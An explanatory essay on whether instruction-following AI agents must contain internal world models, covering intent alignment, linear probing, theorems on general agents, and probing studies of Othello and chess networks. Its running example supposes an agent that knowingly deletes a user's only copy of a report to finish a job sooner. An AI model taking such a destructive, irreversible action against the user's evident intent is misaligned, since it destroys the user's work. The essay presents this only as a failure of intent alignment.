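# Does following intent require an internal world model, and can probing show it?

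## What does it mean to follow an instruction, and what is a world model?

Following an instruction means doing what its words specify in the situation where someone gives it. A world model is an AI system's internal information about the current state of that situation, how actions would change it, or both. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs a world model to follow instructions reliably and serve the intent behind them, and about how to tell whether a system has one. The usual method is probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a chosen fact from a neural network's internal activity.

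Suppose a user tells an AI agent with access to a shared drive to "delete the temporary files". The drive has a folder named "temp" with forty files in it. Thirty-nine are leftovers from programs that have finished running. The fortieth is the only copy of a report, which a colleague saved there in a hurry.

An agent that deletes all forty files has followed the literal instruction on one ordinary reading, since the report is in the temporary folder. On another reading, the report is not a temporary file, because its author meant to keep it. Even the literal meaning of the request therefore depends on facts about the drive. The intent, meaning what the user wants done, is to clear out junk, and the user would almost certainly object to losing the report. An agent that serves this intent leaves the report alone or asks first.

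Representing the situation is separate from following the instruction. Here, an agent represents the situation if its internal activity differs depending on whether a file is the only copy of something. An agent could have that information and still delete the report, or it could spare the report without the information by following a rule such as "never delete Word documents". If nothing the agent has read shows whether other copies exist, it cannot have the information until it searches the other folders.

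The rule about Word documents fails when somebody saves a report as plain text. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is tested or used. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives two real examples. A network for classifying skin lesions tended to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. A system that played the video game Breakout well did far worse after researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels.

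### Intent alignment

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition separates the system's aim from its knowledge. Christiano called the property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns what the system is trying to do. An agent that deletes the report because it has no information about the missing backup has made a mistake, as a well-meaning human assistant might, but it is still intent aligned if it was trying to do what the user wanted. An agent that has the information and deletes the report to finish the job sooner is not intent aligned. More knowledge of the drive would make the well-meaning agent a better assistant without making it more aligned. A world model concerns the system's knowledge, so finding one doesn't show what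 the system is aiming at. The line between knowledge and aim is not always sharp, and Christiano acknowledged that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system.

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stated that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand human intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both a model that follows instructions "only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the shared-drive example, the literal model deletes the report. The presumptuous one might keep a dozen old log files too, because it assumes the user will want them later. Asking about the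 report avoids both errors, but the agent first needs some reason to single that file out from the other thirty-nine.

### State representations and transition models

The technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts and learns from rewards. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes s_t for the state of the environment at time t, a_t for the agent's action and o_t for its observation. The state includes every relevant fact, and the observation depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. Each environment has a distribution p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In the shared drive example, the state includes which files have copies elsewhere, the observation is the folder listing, and the action is a delete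 command.

A state representation is internal activity that encodes the current state of the world, and a transition model predicts how that state changes when the agent acts. Suppose an agent is about to delete the only copy of a report. It needs both to predict that the contents will be lost. With only an accurate state representation, it would have the information that no other copy exists but could not predict what deletion would do. With only a transition model, it could predict that deleting a sole copy destroys its contents, but it might wrongly represent the report as backed up.

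Authors use "world model" for either of these and for other things. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term usually means a learned transition model and a reward predictor, but people also apply it to video generators that do not explicitly represent actions. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts the systems by whether they output pixels (renderers), states (simulators) or actions (planners). Zhu's broad definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires a model to predict how a system evolves under actions, so generating plausible future video is not enough.

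Because these definitions differ so much, two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a network has a world model. Suppose a network encodes the position of every piece on a game board but does not internally predict what a move would do. It lacks a world model in the robotics survey's sense, but it can have one under the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), which requires only a representation of the current state. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that some well-known reinforcement learning systems called "world models" do not necessarily contain one by this definition. Their definition concerns a network's internals, so accurate prediction is not enough to meet it. A look-up table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, but they see no use in saying that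 the table has a model of the game.

Some of the confusion goes away once an author says which questions a world model can answer. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models in this way, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, gives their future positions. A gravitational simulator can also work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. For the shared drive, a map is enough to pick out the files that have no copy. It takes something closer to a simulator to work out what would survive if the agent emptied the folder and the backup server then failed.

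### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from different tokens and produces a new vector for every token. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A large model has thousands of activations per token at every layer, with no labels to show what they represent.

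To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the network on many inputs for which the fact of interest is already known, and records the activation vector h for each input. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its own weight, adds the products, and then adds a constant b. This gives the score w·h + b, where w is the list of the probe's weights. A positive score counts as "yes" and a negative one as "no". Training adjusts w and b to fit the known answers as well as possible, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

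Suppose that h has only two entries, and that the fact of interest is whether a file is an only copy. Training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A file with activations h = (2, 1) gets the score 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, so the probe predicts "only copy". A file with h = (1, 3) gets 2×1 − 1×3 − 1 = −2, so the probe predicts "copy exists". On a plane with the two activations as axes, the probe amounts to a straight line with one answer on each side. Five held-out files might come out like this:

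| File | h | Score | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | only copy | only copy |
| B | (0.5, 1) | −1 | copy exists | copy exists |
| C | (2, 2.5) | 0.5 | only copy | only copy |
| D | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | only copy | copy exists |
| E | (0, 0) | −1 | copy exists | copy exists |

The probe classifies 80% of the files correctly. Always answering "copy exists" would score 60%, so using the activations adds 20 percentage points.

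*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives two cautions about probing. First, a powerful enough probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, which is one reason to keep probes simple. Second, a network may not use information that a probe can recover. The same numbers illustrate the second caution. Suppose that the later layers depend on h only through the sum h₁ + 2h₂, which is 4 for the file with h = (2, 1). If a researcher edits the activations to (0.4, 1.8), the probe's score drops from 2 to −2 and its answer flips to "copy exists", but the sum is still 4, so the network's output does not change. An edit like this, made during a run to test what the activations do, is called an intervention.

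### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg built their definition, published in July 2025, on the linear probe. It has these parts, shown here for the shared drive:

| Symbol | Meaning | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the drive, its files and the people who saved them |
| α | the observation function, from W to X | the program that lists the folder |
| X | the input | the text of the request and the listing |
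| f₁ | the first part of the network, from X to Z | the lower layers |
| Z | the activations | the vectors of all tokens at one layer |
| f₂ | the rest of the network, from Z to Y | the upper layers |
| Y | the output | the command that the agent issues |
| M | the world model | for each file, whether it is an only copy |
| φ | the modelling function, from W to M | a person checking each file for copies |
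| g | the reading function, from Z to M | a linear probe |

The activations Z contain the world model M if g(f₁(α(s))) = φ(s) for every state s of the world. That is, observing the drive, running the lower layers and applying the probe gives the same answer as checking the drive directly. Real networks satisfy this equation only approximately. Li and colleagues treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, possibly alongside cruder rules of thumb.

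The definition would be empty without limits on g and φ, because any function of the activations could be called a model of something. Both must therefore come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, often linear functions for g, and for φ possibly functions that a person can describe and understand.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe recovers M directly from the input. If the folder listing had a column headed "copies", a linear probe on the raw input might do as well as one on the activations. Such cases are more common than one might expect. Li and colleagues note that counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relations such as the one between a country and its capital.

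A world model M is "emergent" if no function as simple as the probe can recover M from the output. Instruction-following tasks can easily fail this condition. If an agent always deletes the files that have copies and keeps the rest, its command reveals which files have copies. A probe that succeeds on a late layer might then be detecting the agent's upcoming choice rather than the fact that should inform it, which is whether each file has a copy.

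A "causal" world model is one the network uses, so M must predict some chosen aspect of the output, such as whether the agent deletes the report. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and others on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron, a single entry in the activations, tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held this neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron did not determine each character, so the world model was causal but not "causally complete", a stronger condition that requires M to determine the whole output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which hold for only some kinds of situation. They leave the effects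 of actions to later work, so their definition covers state representations but not transition models.

### The claims at stake

A statement such as "the agent has a world model of the drive" can mean five different things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

- The information is decodable. A probe can recover from the agent's activations, on held-out examples, whether a file is an only copy.
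- The information is causally used. If a researcher edits the activations so that they encode a backup for the report, an agent that was about to spare the report deletes it.
- The information forms a coherent whole. An agent that encodes the report as an only copy does not also encode a second copy in another folder, and it gives consistent answers however the user words the question.
- The information is needed for the behaviour. No agent could treat only copies correctly across a wide enough range of drives and requests without it. A theorem about general agents aims to prove a claim of this kind for transition models.
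- The information is enough for the behaviour. Any agent that has it will do what the user wants.

Van Duijn and colleagues call a world model weak if the state is merely decodable, and strong if it is also coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations. They judge that the evidence on language models mostly supports the weak sense. The best-known evidence for causal use comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Intervening on activations requires access to a model's weights, which restricts most such research to small models and narrow tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no such work on agents in the middle of a task.

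It is harder to establish, by looking inside a single network, that the information is necessary or sufficient for correct behavior. The agent with the rule about Word documents behaves correctly on many drives without the information, so any claim that the information is necessary must state which situations the claim covers. A single agent that encodes that the report is the only copy and deletes it anyway would refute the claim that the information is sufficient.

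## Must an agent that can carry out many instructions contain a world model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require a world model. His essay "Intelligence without representation" proposed that the world is its own best model, because an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can check the world directly instead of storing a description of it. Brooks was arguing against representations that engineers design by hand. As Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, that leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit models that nobody designed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to test Brooks's view mathematically in *General agents contain world models*.

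On the shared drive, an agent of Brooks's kind would keep no record of which files have copies. It would search the other folders before each deletion. This works for facts about the present, but less well for the consequences of actions, because the agent can only find out what a deletion does by deleting something. If it deletes the only copy of a report, it finds out after the report is lost.

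### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to contradict Brooks. According to the title of their paper, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator better the lower the entropy of the outcome, meaning the less unpredictable the outcome was.

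Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than their paper's title. Richens and colleagues read the theorem as showing, under several strong assumptions, only that an entropy-minimising regulator must have a deterministic policy, which is a rule that always gives the same action for the same observations. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this policy as a model of the system. But a policy that gives the same action in every state is also deterministic. For example, a heater stuck at full power might hold a room at a constant 40 °C. It counts as a good regulator because the temperature never varies, although its behaviour does not depend on the state of the room.

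John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the argument in 2021 by giving the agent information in two stages. The agent first observes data about a system and compresses what it learns into a memory. It later receives a second input that determines its task, and it must act using only that input and the memory. Wentworth assumed that the agent performs optimally, that its memory holds no more information than it needs, and that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best action on some possible task. Under these assumptions, the memory must hold exactly what the data reveal about the system.

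Suppose an agent reads through the shared drive on Monday, takes notes, and on Friday has to act on a request using only those notes. If it knows the request will be "delete the temporary files", a list of files to delete is enough. If the request could be anything, the notes have to cover anything a request might depend on, such as which files have copies and who saved them. The variety of possible instructions therefore forces the agent to keep a model. The argument is weakened by its assumptions of optimal performance and minimal memory, which trained networks generally don't satisfy.

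### A theorem about competent agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind required the agent only to be reasonably good at a wide range of goals. They define a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of P_ss'(a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. They assume that the environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions, that these probabilities stay fixed over time, and that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. They also assume that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The shared drive violates this last assumption, because the agent can't recover the report after deleting the only copy.

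A basic goal specifies a set of desired states, actions or both, and whether the agent must achieve the goal now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of basic goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. With a composite goal, the agent can choose between sequential goals. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

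They count instruction following among the behaviours that such goals describe. However, the agent receives each goal as an exact logical formula, so the theorem does not cover interpreting a request or any part of the user's intent that the formula omits. The format cannot express a standing condition such as "never lose a file", because it has no operator for "always".

The failure rate δ measures competence relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. Now take an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every composite goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Richens and colleagues proved that its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

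|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The agent's architecture and training make no difference. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it takes. Suppose an agent can upload a file over an unreliable connection, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenter tells the agent either to press button A first and then make ten upload attempts of which at most k succeed, or to press button B first and then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed. The agent cannot influence how many uploads succeed, so it can only choose the more likely outcome at the start, and its first action shows which outcome that is. The experimenter then repeats the test for different values of k.

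| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action | Actions allowed with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B | A or B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A | A or B |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A | A |

An optimal agent switches from B to A at k = 7. The estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, or (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it can switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

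Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the outcome. The first button press adds one more, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21.

The bound can be informative even for a mediocre agent. Suppose a transition has P = 0.5 and the agent has δ = 0.5, meaning it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would. At depth 51, the error is at most about 0.14, so the estimate lies between about 0.36 and 0.64. At depth 201, the error is at most about 0.07.

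For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, a perfect agent (δ = 0) and depth 51, it is about 0.02. Depth 51 allows 25 attempts, and an event with a 1% chance fails to occur in all 25 of them 78% of the time. A perfect agent therefore bets on "at most k" for every k, including zero. It would make the same choices on these goals if the event were impossible or had any other probability below about 2.7%. Richens and colleagues note that there can be low-probability transitions that the agent is not required to learn. If the backup server fails once in a hundred deletions, an agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence without any information about these failures.

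Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, then recovered transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. At depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 600, the error for the most experienced agents was 0.031. The recovery worked well on average even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had explicit transition models from the start and used them to plan their actions. The experiment therefore shows that a model inside an agent can be recovered from its behaviour, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

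### Instructions with immediate effects

The bound gives no information for agents that can only handle goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that this limit comes from the agents rather than the method. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy places no bound on any transition probability.

To be optimal at such goals, the agent only needs to choose the best action for each state and each set of target outcomes. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, any policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Someone who sees only the policy cannot rule out this environment, and so cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability. The policy still gives some comparative information, because an action the agent chooses over another must be at least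 as likely to work.

An agent could therefore carry out "open the door" or "delete this file" perfectly without a transition model, if the request covers only what happens next. It would need only a list of which action suits each request in each state. But the theorem assumes that the agent already sees the complete state, so it doesn't show whether the agent needs a state representation to work out which file "this file" is. Many requests that sound immediate also include conditions on what happens later. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete temporary files also wants to be able to open their report next week.

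### Less demanding assumptions

Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions of the main theorem. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced competence at every goal with average competence over the either-or goals that the proof uses, and allowed the agent to choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also covered agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. Without this condition, the agent could flip a coin between A and B and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, whereas the original proof needs goals that list every possible order of successes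 and failures.

This simplification partly answers an objection by Harwood and colleagues, who call the goals in the original theorem unnatural and note that success at them is equivalent to modelling individual transitions. Users don't ask an assistant, for example, to press A and then fail at least three uploads out of ten. Competence at ordinary requests would imply a transition model only if those requests tested the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues expect the result to hold for many other sets of tasks, but they proved it only for specific ones.

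Harwood and colleagues studied a more familiar kind of goal, maximising a single reward. They found that somebody who knows nothing about an environment would learn exactly n log m bits about it from seeing its optimal policy, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions this comes to about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one fixed purpose therefore has to carry much less information about its world than an agent that can take on many purposes.

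### Hidden states

Partial observability matters most for following instructions, because an agent on a shared drive, for example, sees a folder listing and not the whole drive. Cifuentes proved that the result for randomised agents still holds in this case and pointed out that, strangely, it holds even if the agent sees nothing at all. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until enough attempts have happened. It uses its knowledge only to choose that first action, and it can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

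In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assumed instead that the environment returns to its starting conditions after each episode, so an experimenter can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. They showed that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe. Imperfect resets add only a small error.

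Nayebi's result about memory comes closest to showing that an agent needs a state representation. Suppose two histories end with the same folder listing, but in one the agent earlier saw a second copy of the report in another folder, and in the other it looked in that folder and found nothing. The agent must now bet on whether a search would still find the report's text after it deletes the file. Suppose the chance is 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and it will win half its bets on average whatever it bets. An agent that remembered the difference would win 80%, so the forgetful agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 37.5%. Nayebi's theorem generalises this calculation to show that a low enough failure rate rules out any memory that merges histories calling for opposite,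 confident bets.

The result applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no request ever depends on whether the report has a copy, the agent can forget whether it does without doing any worse. Nayebi also showed that an agent may need information that its choices don't fully reveal. For example, the right simple bet on an event is the same whether its chance is 0.6 or 0.9, so an observer can't work out the probability from such bets. Recovering it takes a series of further bets, in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and on lotteries with different known odds.

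### Models recovered from values

Many reinforcement learning systems learn a Q-value for each state and action, which is the total future reward the system expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* when these values determine a transition model. The values for a single goal may not be enough. In a maze with one exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so if two squares are equally far away, the values don't distinguish a move to one from a move to the other. Adding goals in other places helps, because two squares that are equally far from one goal usually differ in their distance from another.

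In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough to determine the world model if its rewards have no special symmetry. If outcomes are random, there must in general be at least as many goals as states, because each goal supplies one equation and the probability of each possible next state is an unknown.

In practice, a few goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated arm to target positions, using only four goals, and extracted a transition model from its Q-values. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had trained only on positions. This is better evidence than the experiment by Richens and colleagues that agents can acquire a transition model without being given one. The method needs access to the agent's learned values,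 not just its choices.

### World models in pieces

A guarantee that covers every goal is only as good as the agent's worst performance, and all real agents are bad at something. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem is unavoidable for non-optimal agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, at some depth, on which such an agent does worse. Because small errors compound, an agent that is 99% as good as the best agent at each sub-goal is less than 1% as good over 500 of them.

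This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem applies at any depth the agent can manage. But they also observed that for any fixed δ below 1, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows. A model recovered from an imperfect agent of this kind cannot be made arbitrarily accurate this way, because the agent's δ does not stay fixed as n grows.

Lu and colleagues therefore examined transitions one at a time. Their procedure tests whether an agent's choices about a transition are consistent with a low failure rate. For transitions that pass, they proved an error bound with one term proportional to 1/n and another proportional to δ when δ is small. In their experiments at depth 100, this bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original bound. The test requires the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit an agent in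 a simulator or a well-understood setting but not in an unknown one.

They illustrated the result in a maze of 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. Here too the agent planned with an explicit model, and it succeeded with the key even though that model was accurate in only some parts of the maze.

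Lu and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned from behaviour. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is planning poorly with a correct model or planning well with an incorrect one. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of the report may have had a wrong model of the backups, or it may have had the right one and used it poorly.

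### Would a lookup table contain a world model?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about policies, which are only mappings from histories and goals to actions. It applies equally to anything that implements the same mapping, including a giant table that lists an action for every case. Two systems can behave identically and have nothing in common inside, so a proof about behaviour establishes nothing about internal structure. Wentworth has raised this objection to results of this type. Richens and colleagues partly concede the point, since they claim that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it for planning.

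The environment in their experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At depth 51, the proof requires one question for each of 26 values of k per combination, or 52,000 questions in total. A table of the answers would fit easily on a phone. Each combination would have a row of Bs followed by a row of As, and the place where the letters change would give the transition probability. Anyone could read the probabilities from the table, but nothing in it works out the consequences of actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's refusal to credit a tic-tac-toe table with a model of the game would seem to apply here as well.

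The best reply to Wentworth's objection is that a table becomes impossible once the agent can handle many more goals than the proof uses. Cifuentes counts on the order of 2^10,200 or more goals of depth 51 with just two alternatives in this small environment, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. A network that handles a fair sample of those goals, including ones not seen in training, cannot have stored each answer separately. It has to compute the answers from something much smaller, and 2,000 transition probabilities plus a planning method would be enough.

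This reply is persuasive but not a proof, because some other compact set of rules might produce the same answers, or answers that are nearly as good. The formal results that do establish something about internal structure assume that the agent's memory is economical. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem requires a memory with nothing superfluous. Nayebi's theorem about merged histories does not require this, but a table indexed by the agent's complete history would satisfy the theorem trivially. With the added assumption that memories make no unnecessary distinctions, Nayebi shows that any two agents with vanishing failure rates on the same tasks have matching memories, up to a relabelling.

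These theorems also do not determine what a probe will find. Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of its activations. This is right for the activations across all goals taken together. On any single run, however, the network needs only enough information to choose its next action, while the recovery procedure combines the agent's choices from thousands of runs with different goals. The transition probabilities could be spread through the weights in a way that no linear probe at a single layer would detect. Conversely, if an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, the recovery procedure may miss the model, and Richens and colleagues accept that probing might find it.

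## What have probes found inside networks trained on board games?

The theorems about capable agents do not show what any particular trained network contains. Some of the most detailed evidence on that comes from networks trained to predict moves in board games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) explains that games are useful because their rules determine the exact position after any list of moves, so researchers always know the true state. The network receives only the moves, not the board. The paper's chess networks predicted legal moves well enough to suggest that they tracked the position, but the paper tested only their predictions and did not examine their activations.

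### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of each disc.

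Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model with eight layers and 512 activations per token at each layer. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, which contained no strategy to learn. Nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before.

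Memorised games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that did not open with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some test boards may have been familiar, since different move orders can lead to the same board, but the move sequences were new.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. On the untrained copy, which also preserves some information about the moves, nonlinear probes were wrong about 25% of the time. The trained network therefore seems to do most of the computation, rather than the probe working out the colours from traces of the moves.

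In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is 62% accurate.

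Whether a linear probe works can depend on how the discs are labelled. In a simplified case, suppose one activation, a, is +1 if the disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another, b, is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when a and b have the same sign, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates these pairs, so a linear probe can't distinguish black from white, but a nonlinear probe can by multiplying a by b. A linear probe for "mine" needs only a. If one probe fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

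Part of the high score is easy to achieve, since the occupied squares are a linear function of the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the linear probe still closes 92% of the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of a baseline that uses the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations during a run until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. When they edited only a single layer, later layers partly restored the original colour from information that the edit had not changed, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward.

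Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a vector at each layer. Here is how their method would work early in a game:

1. Black opens with C5, trapping the white disc on D5. Black now holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, and white holds only E4. White can legally play C4, C6 or E6.
2. The researcher runs the network on this one-move game. White is about to move and the disc on D4 is black, so the probe for D4 gives "yours".
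3. At each layer, the researcher adds a multiple of the D4 probe's weights for "mine" to the activations. The input stays the same.
4. The network finishes the run and predicts white's next move. If the edit works, the predictions should fit a board on which white also holds D4. On that board, C4 is illegal and the legal moves are B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6.

If the network still listed the original three moves, it would make four errors by including C4 and leaving out B6, D6 and F6. Over 1,000 test cases, Nanda and colleagues found an average of 0.10 errors after edits that changed a disc's colour, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When the edit erased a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

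The edited board in this example could not occur in a real game, because black's first move always leaves white with a single disc. Li and colleagues tested their own method on 1,000 such impossible boards and averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit. This is strong evidence that the network's internal board representation causally affects its predictions, because the network could not have learned the right answers from games containing those boards.

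The network's internal representation of the board explains only part of what it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But edits to the board representation also worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler cues.

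The basic finding holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Nanda and colleagues had much less success probing an Othello network trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had been trained on too few games. He used about 120 times as many, training networks to predict the text of 16 million human chess games one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

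A linear probe identified the contents of each square on the chessboard, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on an untrained network. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, without changing the text of the game. Judged against a board without that piece, only 41% of the unedited network's moves were legal, mostly because it tried to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was less precise than those in Othello. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

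The network also encoded the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then built a vector pointing from low skill to high skill. Adding it to the activations raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started from 20 random moves. In ordinary games, adding it made little difference, but subtracting it cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

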